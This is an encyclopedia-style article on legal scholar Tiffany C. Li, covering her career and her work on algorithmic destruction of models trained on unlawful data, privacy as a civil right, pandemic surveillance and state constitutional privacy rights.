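# Tiffany C. Li: career and work on privacy, artificial intelligence and platform law

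## Education, legal practice and academic posts

Tiffany C. Li is an American legal scholar who writes about privacy, artificial intelligence and online platform law. Since 2026 she has been an associate professor at Southwestern Law School in Los Angeles. Her best-known article, "Algorithmic Destruction" (2022), argues that when a company trains a machine learning model on data it had no right to use, deleting the data is not enough. Her other articles cover privacy as a civil right, surveillance during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the habit of describing AI policy as a race between countries.

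According to Li's July 2026 CV, Daniel Solove and Paul Schwartz excerpt two of Li's articles in their casebook *Information Privacy Law*. The CV also lists more than 215 citations, in law and computer science, for a 2018 paper on AI and the right to be forgotten that Li wrote with Eduard Fosch Villaronga and Peter Kieseberg.

### Education and early legal work

Li received a BA in English from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2010 and a JD, the standard American law degree, from Georgetown in 2014. At UCLA, Li won a prize for writing on Chinese politics. Li, a native speaker of English and Mandarin, continued to work on China after law school, presenting a paper on Chinese privacy law in 2016 and co-writing a guide to the country's new rating system for citizens in 2017.

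Her student placements included the State Department's consular bureau, the enforcement bureau of the Federal Communications Commission and a financial company in Taipei. After Georgetown she was a legal fellow at the search engine Ask.com in Oakland (2014–2015), then legal and privacy fellow at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, in San Francisco (2015–2016). From 2016 to 2017 she was commercial counsel in New York for General Assembly, a company that teaches coding and other technology skills.

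Li is a member of the California bar. She also holds practitioner certifications from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, the trade body for people who handle privacy compliance. The certifications cover US privacy law, European privacy law, privacy management and privacy technology.

### Yale and the Wikimedia initiative

Li's first academic post was at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, a research centre for law and technology. Li was a resident fellow and directed the Wikimedia/Yale Law School Initiative on Intermediaries and Information. An intermediary is any service that carries other people's material, such as an internet provider, a search engine, a social network or Wikipedia. *WIII Fellow* (2021), Yale Law School's advertisement for the job Li had held, describes a centre that puts on nearly 100 events a year and whose fellows are often recent graduates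 heading for university or policy careers.

The Wikimedia Foundation (2017) announced the initiative in July of that year and helped to pay for it. The research fellow was to begin by studying the "right to link", the freedom to link to a page without being legally liable for its content, and the laws and lawsuits that threatened that right. Broader research on platform liability would follow, along with academic events and proposals for new law. The Foundation had a stake in this work because Wikipedia depends on the legal protections that the initiative set out to defend, and it openly mentioned advocacy in its announcement. The fellow's duties in the 2021 advertisement likewise include scholarship, policy advocacy and liaison between Yale and the Foundation. The post therefore combined research with advocacy, although the title of one of Li's 2019 essays, "Expand Intermediary Liability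 to Protect Reality Itself", suggests that she did not simply argue the Foundation's position.

Li's CV dates both the fellowship and the directorship to 2016–2018, but late 2017 to mid-2019 looks more accurate, at least for the directorship. The Foundation was still taking applications for the fellow's job in July 2017, and the WashingTech Podcast (2017) introduced Li as the initiative's leader that November. She was still signing herself that way in May 2019, in *Introducing 'New Controversies in Intermediary Liability Law'* (2019), the opening post of an essay collection she edited. The CV also lists two events that she organised at Yale in early 2019. Li has been an affiliated fellow of the Information Society Project since 2018, according to her CV, and has kept that affiliation through every later move.

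At Yale, Li ran workshops on platform regulation, one of which led to her report *Intermediaries & Private Speech Regulation* (2019). In April 2018, weeks after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data, she organised a panel on the legal issues. She also led a reading group called "The Changing Right to Privacy", according to her 2023 CV. Alongside her main posts, she was affiliated with technology policy centres at the University of California, Berkeley (2015–2016), Princeton (2016–2018) and the University of North Carolina (2021–2022).

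### Teaching posts since 2019

From 2019 to 2021, Li was a visiting clinical assistant professor at Boston University School of Law. A law school clinic is a course in which students represent real clients under the supervision of licensed lawyers. BU Law's *Tiffany C. Li* lists her as part of the BU/MIT Technology Law Clinic, which gave free advice to students at Boston University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whose research or business ideas raised legal questions.

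MIT News' *MIT-BU law clinics help students bring innovations into the world* describes the clinic's work midway through Li's time there. Clients came with questions about collecting data, scraping websites, encryption and disclosure. Many were computer scientists who worried that their research might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. The clinic advised MIT researchers who had found bias in several companies' facial-analysis programs, helping them comply with computer access law and show the companies the results before publication. It did similar work for a team that had found security holes in a mobile voting app already used in the 2018 midterm elections. In its first year, before Li arrived, it had sued the CIA for records about the agency's Twitter account. Law students did most of the advising. Together with a sister clinic for start-ups, the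 clinic had helped more than 750 student teams by 2020. The two clinics merged in 2023, according to BU Law's *BU/MIT Student Innovations Law Clinic*.

Li moved to the University of New Hampshire's law school in Concord in 2021 as an assistant professor, and taught internet law, privacy law, trademark law and professional responsibility there until 2023. "Algorithmic Destruction" dates from these years. In 2021 she also began a master's degree in AI ethics and society at the University of Cambridge, which she finished in 2023. In her thesis, she compared AI laws and quasi-legal frameworks in the European Union, the United States and China. She read them partly as stories that states tell about technology, and concluded that most governments concentrate on managing risk and so miss how AI systems order social life.

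Li was an associate professor at the University of San Francisco School of Law from 2023 to 2026. In *USF Welcomes New Full-Time Faculty*, Lindsay asked each new faculty member why they had come, and Li answered, "I believe the study of law can empower individuals and communities." *Tiffany Li*, a UCLA alumni profile from this period, lists courses in internet law, privacy law, AI law and intellectual property.

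Li was also academic director of the school's Master of Laws (LLM) in intellectual property and technology law. The degree is for people who already have a law degree or can practise law abroad, and the university especially encourages patent and trademark practitioners to apply (University of San Francisco, *Intellectual Property & Technology Law, LLM*). It takes one academic year of full-time study and requires 25 units of credit, at least 12 of them in intellectual property, as well as a seminar with a substantial research paper. Lawyers who trained abroad take extra courses on the American legal system and American legal writing, but otherwise attend the same classes as JD students. From 2024 Li also chaired the law school's international programmes committee.

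Li moved to Southwestern Law School in 2026. Her courses there include privacy and torts, a standard first-year subject in American law schools that covers civil wrongs such as negligence and defamation. Her faculty profile, *Tiffany Li*, includes a statement on legal education that says "you've got to learn the rules of the game," even if the deck may be stacked.

### Public writing and honours

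Li's main outlet for public writing was a column on technology and privacy for MSNBC from 2020 to 2023. Her CV lists 23 pieces, the first on contact-tracing apps in October 2020. In others she criticised Apple's plan to scan for images of child abuse, warned about vaccine passports, and examined what a mobile phone could reveal about its owner's reproductive health after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Before the column, she had written for outlets including Slate, the Atlantic and the Washington Post. She has also published satire in McSweeney's, some of it mocking universities.

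In 2016 Li became a Fellow of Information Privacy, a designation of the privacy professionals' association, and a fellow of the Internet Law & Policy Foundry, a programme for people starting out in the field. She received a Transatlantic Digital Debates fellowship from the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, in 2017, and a fellowship from the American Bar Association's intellectual property section in 2018. In 2019 the legal research company Fastcase named her to its annual Fastcase 50 list. Its citation, Fastcase's *Tiffany Li*, singled out her work at Yale on platform liability and online speech, and gave deepfakes as an example of the new threats her research prepares the law to meet. She helped plan a conference on AI and cybersecurity for judges and lawyers of the federal Second Circuit (2021–2022), and sat on the programme committee of the main computer science conference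 on algorithmic fairness in 2023.

### Legal and technical background

The United States has no general privacy statute. Federal laws instead cover particular kinds of data, such as medical records held by doctors and insurers, or information that websites collect from children under 13. A heart rate in a hospital file has federal protection that the same reading in a fitness app usually lacks. States fill some of the gaps. California passed the first broad consumer privacy law in 2018, and many other states have followed. Law360's *Top Privacy And AI Developments Of 2026* (2026) reported that this patchwork had started to grow again.

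The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, handles much of what remains. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that promises to keep data private and then sells it has deceived its customers. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

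Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, people have a right to erasure, also called the right to be forgotten. They can require an organisation to delete their personal data if, for instance, it processed the data unlawfully, or if they withdraw their consent and the organisation has no other legal ground for keeping it. Freedom of expression is one of the limits on this right.

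Intermediary liability is the legal responsibility of online platforms for what their users post. The central rule in the United States is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of someone else's words. If a user defames a neighbour on a forum, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not the forum. The rule does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property, and under a separate system for copyright, hosts must remove infringing material when notified. This immunity allows the Wikimedia Foundation to leave the editing of Wikipedia to volunteers, as *Wikipedia and Intermediary Immunity* explains. Li argued in 2019 that the field had long extended beyond these few statutes.

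A machine learning model consists of many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train a face recognition model, developers run photographs through it, measure how far each answer is from the correct one, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many times, often with millions of pictures. The company can then delete the photographs from its servers and the system will recognise faces exactly as well as before, because whatever it learned from them is now in the parameters. Each picture slightly changed many parameters, and each parameter reflects many pictures, so there is usually no single entry that an engineer could look up and delete.

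## Deleting data, deleting models: the argument for algorithmic destruction

Li's first article on deletion is mostly about databases, where an engineer can at least find the entry that someone wants deleted. In *Humans Forget, Machines Remember*, Fosch Villaronga, Kieseberg and Li (2018) object to the metaphor of forgetting in the right to be forgotten. The right took its modern shape in 2014, when the European Union's highest court sided with a Spanish man who wanted Google to remove links about the auction of his repossessed home. Such a request amounts to asking other people to forget something. The three argue that lawmakers then applied the same idea to computers, as though machines forget the way people do. European law requires "erasure" but does not define it.

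They show what erasure involves by following one record through MySQL, a common database program. The records sit in a chain, each pointing to the next. When a user deletes one, the program redirects the pointer that led to it, so that searches skip it, and lists its space as available for reuse. The record stays on the disk until new data overwrites it. That can take a long time, because adding data at the end is often quicker than looking for gaps. Copies also remain in backups, in duplicate databases, and in the logs that let the program recover from a crash. Overwriting some of those logs can break the database. A company that has "deleted" a record may therefore only have removed it from the search index, and the law did not make clear whether that was enough.

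The article concludes that it may be impossible for AI to truly forget. Its database evidence supports only the weaker claim that thorough deletion takes a lot of resources and is sometimes risky. It has less evidence on machine learning itself. It cites experiments, some of them Kieseberg's own, in which removing random data points had no large effect on several classification algorithms, while anonymising the data distorted the results badly. But real deletion requests would not be random. People who want their data removed may have something in common, in which case the system would lose its examples of that kind of person.

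Those experiments concern how well a system works after some of its data is deleted. Four years later, Li took up the separate question of whether a model already trained on that data keeps any of it.

### The algorithmic shadow

In "Algorithmic Destruction" (SMU Law Review, 2022), Li uses the term *algorithmic shadow* for the lasting imprint that training data leaves on a model. The shadow remains even if a company honours every request to delete data. Li treats the resulting harms as a new category of privacy harm, and her summary of the article specifically mentions biased systems. She argues that the law therefore needs a remedy that applies to the model itself, and suggests algorithmic destruction, the deletion of models trained on wrongly obtained data, either instead of existing privacy remedies or alongside them.

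Li's "algorithmic shadow" covers both memorisation and inference, and *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) discusses both when it takes up the term. Google researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 pieces of its training data word for word, and language models have revealed people's names and addresses through this kind of memorisation. A model trained on many people's data can also be used to infer a stranger's health or sexual orientation, even if the training set held nothing about that stranger. Memorisation ties the harm to a particular person's data, but the ability to make inferences usually comes from everyone's data together, so it remains when any one person's data is removed.

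Personal data also leaves more of a shadow in some models than in others. In *From Algorithmic Destruction to Algorithmic Imprint*, Belkadi and Jasserand refer only to "potential" traces of personal data and raise the possibility of more granular legal assessments.

Li proposes algorithmic destruction both as a remedy that a regulator or court could impose on a company that has broken the law, and as a right that individuals could invoke under privacy statutes. She accepts that such a right would add to companies' compliance burdens, could harm smaller firms and might chill innovation. She also expects the threat of destruction to make companies more careful with data.

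According to Wilf-Townsend, no law had given individuals a right to model deletion by 2025. California had moved partway towards one. Tech Policy Press' *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead* says that Assembly Bill 1008, from September 2024, lets consumers exercise their deletion rights over AI systems capable of outputting personal information. That wording fits memorisation better than inference, since a face recognition model, for example, may never output anyone's photograph.

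### Ten million photographs

To compare the options, suppose a company trains a face recognition model on 10 million photographs. It had no right to use 10,000 of them (0.1%), because they came from former users whose pictures it had promised to delete.

Deleting the 10,000 photographs stops the company from training on them again and hackers from stealing them from its servers, but it does not change the model already trained on them.

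Deleting the model removes the algorithmic shadow completely, but also everything the model learned from the other 9,990,000 photographs. The company can immediately start training a replacement on those photographs, so the penalty is the cost of a second training run and the time without a product. A firm with a small face recognition model may be able to bear that, but a training run for the most powerful language models costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to estimates that Wilf-Townsend collects.

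The company could also retrain without the 10,000 photographs and keep the old model running until the new one is ready. The new model will probably recognise faces about as well as the old one did, including those of the former users, since these systems routinely match people whose photographs were not in the training data. Retraining would therefore satisfy a former user who objected to the misuse of a photograph, but it would do almost nothing for one who feared that the system would pick them out of a crowd.

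Machine unlearning aims to achieve the same result as retraining for less money. Some methods require preparation before training. For example, the company could have split its photographs into 100 groups of 100,000, trained a separate small model on each, and combined their answers. If the unlawful pictures are all in one group, the company retrains only that group's model, which is about 1% of the work. If they are scattered at random, each group contains about 100 of them, so the company has to retrain every model and saves nothing.

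Other unlearning methods alter a finished model, for instance by training it further so that it performs worse on the unlawful pictures but about as well as before on the rest. This takes little computation, but the result is hard to check. A model has no entry for each picture that testers could look up, so they rely on indirect signs, such as unusual confidence when the model is given one of those pictures again. Wilf-Townsend cites a 2024 evaluation of unlearning in language models, in which the methods generally failed to prevent privacy leaks and could make the models perform worse.

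Li's abstract gives "algorithmic disgorgement" and "machine unlearning" as other names for algorithmic destruction, although unlearning is meant to save the model that destruction would discard. Jevan Hutson, who co-wrote an article in favour of model deletion, described unlearning to UW Law as a suite of techniques for removing data from models, where it is much harder to delete than in a database. Wilf-Townsend lists unlearning among the alternatives to deleting a model, as do Frazier and Lee (2026) in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare. A right to unlearning would require much less of a company than a right to destruction, and its effectiveness would be limited by the available methods. Li's definition and the government orders she builds on suggest that she means destroying the model.

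### The orders that came first

Li did not invent the remedy, which the FTC first used in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica. According to Wilf-Townsend, the agency accused the firm of collecting personal information from Facebook users after falsely telling them that it would take nothing that identified them. The firm then used the data, which covered tens of millions of people, to train algorithms for targeting political and commercial advertisements. The FTC ordered it to delete the data and any work product, including algorithms and equations, "that originated, in whole or in part," from the data.

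The next case, in 2021, involved Everalbum, a photo storage company. It had trained face recognition on its users' photographs, misled them about their control over this, and kept the photographs of people who had deactivated their accounts and believed their pictures had been deleted. The FTC required it to delete the photographs and any models or algorithms developed even partly from that data. In March 2022, the agency obtained nearly identical terms from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which it accused of illegally collecting children's information through a weight-loss app.

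The FTC had been more lenient in 2019, when it fined Google over children's data on YouTube but let the company keep the algorithm that the data had improved. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, dissented partly for that reason and later called the Everalbum order "an important course correction." Another commissioner, Slaughter, gave the rationale for such orders in *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, arguing that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm developed with it.

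In 2021 the Supreme Court held that one of the FTC's main statutes did not let the agency recover wrongful profits. Margot Kaminski, a law professor who reviewed the later literature for Jotwell, suspects that the commissioners also wanted model deletion as a replacement. Wilf-Townsend thinks model deletion survives the ruling because it takes no money and concerns only the future use of the model.

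Li called the FTC's turn to algorithmic destruction one of its "most revolutionary" decisions on AI. She justified it by what the model continues to do, rather than by what the company gained, which is Slaughter's concern. Wilf-Townsend cites Li for the view that deletion mainly prevents a continuing wrong. The two justifications can lead to different conclusions. If a language model has memorised one person's home address, the developer has gained almost nothing from it, but the person still has good reason to want it removed. Li would also extend the practice by adding an individual right to deletion, so the decision would no longer be the agency's.

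The FTC has kept using the remedy, though unevenly. In 2023 it told the camera maker Ring to delete affected models unless this was technically infeasible. That same year it let Amazon keep models trained on children's recordings from its Alexa voice assistant, and barred the company only from training on recordings that were due for deletion.

Private litigants now want models deleted too. In its copyright suit against OpenAI, The New York Times has asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. By early 2024, four of 16 copyright complaints over generative AI had asked for models to be destroyed. The Copyright Act allows, but does not require, a court to order the destruction of items that can be used to make unlawful copies.

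When Wilf-Townsend's article appeared in 2025, no court had ruled on whether model deletion was appropriate. The FTC works almost entirely through settlements, so nobody had tested its authority either. Copyright cases can also settle on the older remedy of data deletion, which Li considers inadequate. The NALSAR Tech Law Forum notes that Anthropic, in settling one such case, promised to remove the pirated datasets it had downloaded from two online "shadow libraries".

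### How much bad data condemns a model?

Wilf-Townsend objects to the phrase "in whole or in part." Read literally, it creates what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a single unlawful 500-word blog post could require the destruction of a large language model. He calculates that the complete works of Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009% of the text that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. If using Shakespeare turned out to be illegal, the rule would still require destroying the whole model, including its ability to write code and translate.

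Traditional disgorgement takes from wrongdoers only the profit attributable to the wrong. Wilf-Townsend thinks the early orders were probably fair, because Cambridge Analytica's and Everalbum's models seem to have got most of their value from the unlawful data. He worries about the next cases, which may involve general-purpose models and private plaintiffs. Someone with a tiny claim could threaten a company's main asset and extract a settlement far larger than the harm.

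He proposes that a judge first make a rough estimate of how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is likely to be appropriate. If only a small part does, the judge should look at how culpable the company was, weigh the hardship to each side and to the public, and consider milder orders such as filters on the model's output. He compares the problem to a building that extends onto a neighbour's land. Courts usually let the building stand and make the builder pay if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder did not know the building crossed the boundary.

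Under this test, the invented company would probably keep its model, because its unlawful photographs are only 0.1% of the total and nothing suggests that they were especially valuable. The broken promise counts against it, however, and a judge who found a pattern of broken promises might decide otherwise. A small share of the data can also provide a large share of a model's value. Suppose the company had trained a general model on the 9,990,000 lawful pictures, then used the 10,000 unlawful ones, all passport photographs, to adapt it for border control, the only use that customers pay for. The unlawful photographs would still be 0.1% of the data, but they could account for most of the model's value.

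Li concedes that model deletion could chill innovation, and Wilf-Townsend cites her on this point. But she also counts the remedy's severity as an advantage, because it raises the risks for careless companies. Wilf-Townsend replies that a penalty may reasonably be a multiple of the harm, but only up to a limit. That seems right, and it is a stronger objection to Li's proposed right than to the remedy, because an agency can decline to bring a disproportionate case, while private claimants have little reason to hold back.

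Li's argument is stronger where the harm continues. A chatbot that gives out someone's address harms that person even if the address was a trillionth of the training data. Wilf-Townsend's test allows for this, since even a small amount of data can justify deleting a model that keeps causing real harm if nothing milder will stop it.

His test has a drawback, which Kaminski points out. Much of the appeal of model deletion was that nobody had to put a price on a privacy violation, but his test brings pricing back by requiring a judge to work out what share of a model's value came from which data.

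### Who else depends on the model

Christina Lee, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, starts from how companies build AI. One firm may gather the data, another train a large general model, a third adapt it, and many more put it into products. Lee's article, "Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement", was still forthcoming in the UC Irvine Law Review when she discussed it on the podcast in August 2026. In Kaminski's summary, an order to destroy a model often does little to the real wrongdoer, who may be elsewhere in the supply chain, and may seriously harm firms that did nothing wrong. If the invented company had licensed its model to a hospital to check patients' identities, the hospital would lose its system because of a promise it never knew about.

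Li's concession about smaller firms partly answers this, since many downstream firms will be small, but it does not address the point about the wrongdoer. Li's case for a right to destruction relies on deterrence, and a penalty deters only if it falls on whoever misused the data. Wilf-Townsend adds a related problem with models that anyone can download. An order against Meta, for example, would not reach the millions of copies of its Llama model that other people already hold, so the shadow would survive the destruction of the original.

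Lee also argues that the FTC has been using one name for two remedies. The early orders concerned where a model's data came from. The 2024 order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, also concerned what the system did, because its face recognition had wrongly flagged customers as criminals. The FTC made the company delete its models and tell third parties that had received the data to delete theirs. Lee compares this second kind of order to a product recall, which requires a pattern of hazardous defects but no proof of wrongdoing. Recalls range from warning labels and small repairs to a halt in production and refunds.

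The distinction helps with a problem that Li's single term obscures. If the invented company retrained its model without the 10,000 photographs, the model would no longer depend on unlawfully obtained data, but it could still identify strangers. Someone who objects to that power is objecting to how the company uses the model, and would object even if every photograph had been lawful. Li's definition of destruction depends on wrongly obtained data, so it does not cover that case, whereas a recall could.

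### A fair use test for personal data

By 2023 Li was also working on a proposal that, by contrast, would allow more uses of personal data in AI systems, arguing that current privacy laws prevent many beneficial ones. Li planned to adapt a four-factor framework similar to the fair use test in American copyright law, which permits some uses of protected works without the owner's permission. Judges decide which uses are fair by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. The project appears to be unpublished, as the July 2026 CV does not list it.

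A fair use test would come before any question of remedy, because destruction applies only to models built on data that a company had no right to use. The test would help settle which data that is. If the 10,000 photographs passed, the company could keep both the photographs and the model.

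## Privacy as a civil right, in a pandemic and in state constitutions

In *Privacy as/and Civil Rights* (2021), Li asks who suffers most when companies misuse personal data, and whether the law should treat that unequal harm as discrimination. The article appeared in an issue of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* dated 2021 but published in 2022, which gave Li time to add a conclusion on *Dobbs*, the June 2022 decision in which the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* and ended the national right to abortion.

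### What a civil right to privacy would do

American lawyers usually distinguish civil liberties from civil rights. A civil liberty limits what the government may do to anyone, as when the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. A civil right protects people from discrimination, including by private parties such as landlords and employers. Judges have mostly treated privacy as a civil liberty, and legislators have mostly treated it as a consumer matter. Li argues that privacy is also a civil right, alongside rights in voting, housing and employment. She builds on a 2020 speech by Alvaro Bedoya, later an FTC commissioner, who made much the same argument.

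Li observes that Americans have never had equal privacy. In the 1960s the FBI's COINTELPRO programme spied on Black civil rights leaders, and in 2017 a whistleblower exposed another programme aimed at Black activists. Exposure also harms some people more than others. Li points to a passage that Justice Sonia Sotomayor quoted in a 2012 case about GPS tracking. It lists trips a tracker would reveal: to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic, an AIDS treatment centre, a mosque, a gay bar. From most of these trips, an observer could guess that the driver belongs to a group that discrimination law protects, or ought to. Someone in such a group may need stronger protection to have as much privacy as everyone else.

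People also need privacy to fight discrimination, because activists have to meet, read and plan unobserved. Hiding can also be a form of protest, which the law professor Scott Skinner-Thompson calls "performative privacy". His examples include encrypting messages and wearing a hoodie. Many protesters wore hoodies after a neighbourhood watchman shot Trayvon Martin, a Black 17-year-old who was wearing one, in 2012. Li adds that this kind of protest is riskier for some people, since a Black man in a hoodie often has more reason than a white woman to fear that police will stop him.

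Li also draws on Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks, who developed the idea of "cyber civil rights". In their view, harassment that drives women off a web forum can exclude them as effectively as a "Men only" sign on a building. Li applies this idea to physical spaces. If a public square has large cameras that stream to the internet, some women will stay away, and she thinks the law could treat that as a civil rights violation too.

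Li wants courts to hear privacy claims under the Equal Protection Clause, the part of the Constitution that forbids states to discriminate. She wants Congress to pass a general privacy law allowing people to sue over privacy violations that amount to discrimination, and over the disproportionate use of surveillance technology against marginalised groups. She also thinks civil procedure should do more to reduce the advantage rich litigants have over poor ones, because a right to sue for invasion of privacy is of little use to someone who cannot afford a lawyer. Finally, she wants privacy to be a positive right, which would oblige the government to create the conditions for it.

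Li's argument is weakest where it moves from unequal harm to unconstitutional discrimination. Since 1976 the Supreme Court has held that a law does not violate equal protection merely because it harms one race more than another; the challenger has to show that the government meant to discriminate. Li's proposed claims are largely about effects. A city that puts cameras where it records the most crime may film its Black residents far more than its white ones, but under current doctrine it could cite crime as its reason and would probably win. *Dobbs* makes the problem worse for her, because the majority also rejected the argument that abortion bans discriminate by sex. Her proposals for Congress are stronger, because a statute can cover practices with discriminatory effects, as employment and housing laws already do.

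A second difficulty is that a city could make surveillance equal by filming everybody. Li's positive right to a certain amount of privacy would rule that out, but an argument about discrimination supports only a right to an equal amount. In a footnote, she replies "To which I say, oh well" to the related objection that a duty to make equality possible is no different from a duty not to make it impossible.

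### Allen and Muhawe's reply

Li names Anita Allen, a philosopher and law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, among her influences. In *Is Privacy Really a Civil Right?*, Allen and Muhawe (2025) place Li in a "privacy-and-civil-rights" movement that formed over about ten years. They share the movement's aims and call Li's discussion "generally helpful", but criticize her for not clearly separating three claims.

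One claim is that privacy protects civil rights. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), whose members risked their jobs and their lives if the state exposed them. Another claim is that civil rights protect privacy, as when fair housing law protects a family's access to the home where it has its private life. The strongest claim is that privacy is itself a civil right. Allen and Muhawe accept that all of these could be true. But much of Li's best material, including COINTELPRO, is evidence that privacy protects civil rights, not that it is one.

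They find little support for the third in the history of American civil rights law. Martin Luther King Jr. lived under constant FBI surveillance but never took up information privacy as a civil rights cause. Thurgood Marshall, the NAACP's most celebrated lawyer and later a Supreme Court justice, urged the organisation to hand over its membership list, apparently because he did not want it to be seen defying a court.

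Privacy has also worked against civil rights. In 1829 North Carolina's highest court overturned the conviction of a man who had wounded an enslaved woman, leaving masters' treatment of enslaved people largely beyond the law's reach. In 1959 the philosopher Hannah Arendt opposed compulsory school desegregation partly because she thought it invaded parents' private rights over their children. Alan Westin, a founder of modern privacy scholarship, worried in 1967 that the Civil Rights Act would make the government collect more personal data, since officials cannot check whether an employer discriminates by race without records of race. Li faces a similar difficulty, because proving that a city watches its Black residents more closely requires knowing which residents are Black.

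Li discusses privacy's elitist origins, noting that the two lawyers who proposed the American right to privacy in 1890 may have been thinking of wealthy families in the gossip pages. She treats this as a flaw that reform can fix, whereas Allen and Muhawe think the conflict between privacy and equality will keep coming back.

They still answer the question in their title with a qualified yes. American statutes have not made privacy a civil right, they say, but it deserves to become one. They draw on the legal theorist Robin West, for whom civil rights include freedom from discrimination and whatever legal protection people need to take part in civic life and develop their abilities. West's account gives Li's positive right a better foundation than Li does, because it implies that a city that films everyone wrongs them even if it treats them all alike.

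The real disagreement is about what the label will achieve. Li expects that writing civil rights into a federal privacy law would send a signal, at home and to other countries. Allen and Muhawe went through the legislation and found little to encourage her:

- California's consumer privacy law forbids businesses to discriminate against customers for using their rights under that law, and otherwise says nothing about discrimination.
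- Virginia's forbids data processing that breaks anti-discrimination laws already in force.
- A federal bill with a section on civil rights and algorithms cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, and then stalled.
- The House version of its 2024 successor lost its civil rights provisions altogether, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law withdrew its support.
- Brazil passed a law in 2014 whose usual English title includes the words "Civil Rights Framework", and it did not restrain the use of facial recognition there.

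They suspect the movement may have peaked. More than 30 civil rights organisations wrote to the FTC about commercial surveillance in June 2024 without calling privacy a civil right.

Allen and Muhawe suggest that applying existing civil rights laws to privacy harms might be easier than creating a new right. Li's own example of housing adverts supports this. Fair housing groups and the federal housing department accused Facebook of letting advertisers discriminate in who saw their housing adverts. Li argues that users whose data Facebook used to exclude them suffered an unequal privacy harm as well as a housing one, but the Fair Housing Act was enough to bring the case. That Act would not help people who live under the cameras in a heavily policed neighbourhood, because nobody has refused them a flat or a job. A new right would add most in cases like theirs, but courts would also be hardest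 to persuade in those cases.

### Emergency surveillance

Li had already written about unequal privacy in two 2021 law review articles on Covid-19. *Privacy in Pandemic*, written during the pandemic, surveys the technologies that governments and companies had adopted: contact tracing, heat sensing, medical AI, healthcare robots, and the video platforms that people suddenly used for work and study. *Post-Pandemic Privacy Law* focuses more on what would remain afterwards.

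Li writes that few people would question a public health measure in a deadly outbreak, whatever its effect on privacy. Governments and organisations therefore collected data on an unprecedented scale with little opposition. She predicts that this inattention to privacy will lead to greater losses once the emergency is over, and concludes that legislators need a framework for privacy both during the emergency and after it. She calls for large and small reforms to privacy law that take account of inequality and of how the technology works. Her stated goal is a society that protects both civil liberties and public health.

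Contact tracing showed that protecting both privacy and public health depends a good deal on engineering. In Apple and Google's system, each phone broadcast random codes over Bluetooth and stored the codes of phones nearby. A person who tested positive could upload their own codes, and other phones would check for a match. No central authority learned who had met whom. Singapore's app, TraceTogether, also used Bluetooth, but the health ministry could link the codes to phone numbers. This let officials find and call an infected person's contacts, which the Apple and Google design did not.

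Li's prediction of lasting privacy losses is the part of her case most open to doubt, and the record since then is mixed. Singapore's experience supports the prediction. Its government had said it would use the data only for contact tracing, but disclosed in January 2021 that police could obtain it for criminal investigations. In the United States, however, many states switched off their exposure apps when the federal health emergency ended in May 2023. Remote work and teaching have lasted much better than the emergency measures. They also cause what Li calls "context collapse", the blurring of settings that people used to keep apart. For example, a pupil who joins a lesson from a shared bedroom shows the class more of their family's life than a pupil with their own room does.

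Li's emphasis in her journalism shifted as the pandemic went on, but it is hard to find a principle that she gave up. In April 2020 she published an article in Slate headlined "Give All My Data to Google and the CDC". In April 2021 she warned MSNBC's readers about vaccine passports. The two pieces concern different demands. The CDC, the federal public health agency, can use data to follow an outbreak, while a vaccine passport lets a restaurant or an airline turn someone away. That is much closer to the unequal access that worries her in the civil rights article, which also mentions how unevenly vaccines reached poorer countries. Her law review articles make the same concession about emergencies and also express fear of what follows them.

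Li has also won a Privacy Papers for Policymakers award for her privacy scholarship. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, gives the award to academic work it considers useful to legislators and regulators.

### Phones after *Roe*

Li published an MSNBC column, "In post-Roe America, your cell phone is now a reproductive privacy risk", the day after the *Dobbs* decision. The conclusion of her civil rights article discusses the same risk. Where abortion is a crime, prosecutors could use a phone's location to show that its owner visited a clinic, and emails or messages to show that someone sought an abortion or helped someone else get one. Li considers this a civil rights matter because the burden is unequal. She notes that Black women are more likely to live in states with bans, to seek abortions and to die in childbirth.

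A Nebraska case soon bore out the warning about messages. In the summer of 2022 it became public that police there had obtained a mother's Facebook conversations with her teenage daughter about abortion pills. The mother later went to prison. The police had a warrant, so the usual safeguard against surveillance had worked as designed. A warrant requires evidence of a crime, and once a state makes abortion a crime, messages like these provide that evidence. Data privacy therefore gives limited protection unless the law also protects the decision to have an abortion.

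### Eleven state constitutions

The federal Constitution does not mention privacy, and the Supreme Court can narrow a right it has inferred. Li's "State Constitutional Rights to Privacy" (Georgia Law Review, 2025) examines the eleven states whose constitutions do mention it: Alaska, Arizona, California, Florida, Hawaii, Illinois, Louisiana, Montana, New Hampshire, South Carolina and Washington. A state may protect its residents more than the federal Constitution requires, and its highest court has final authority over what its own constitution means, so *Dobbs* left these provisions in force.

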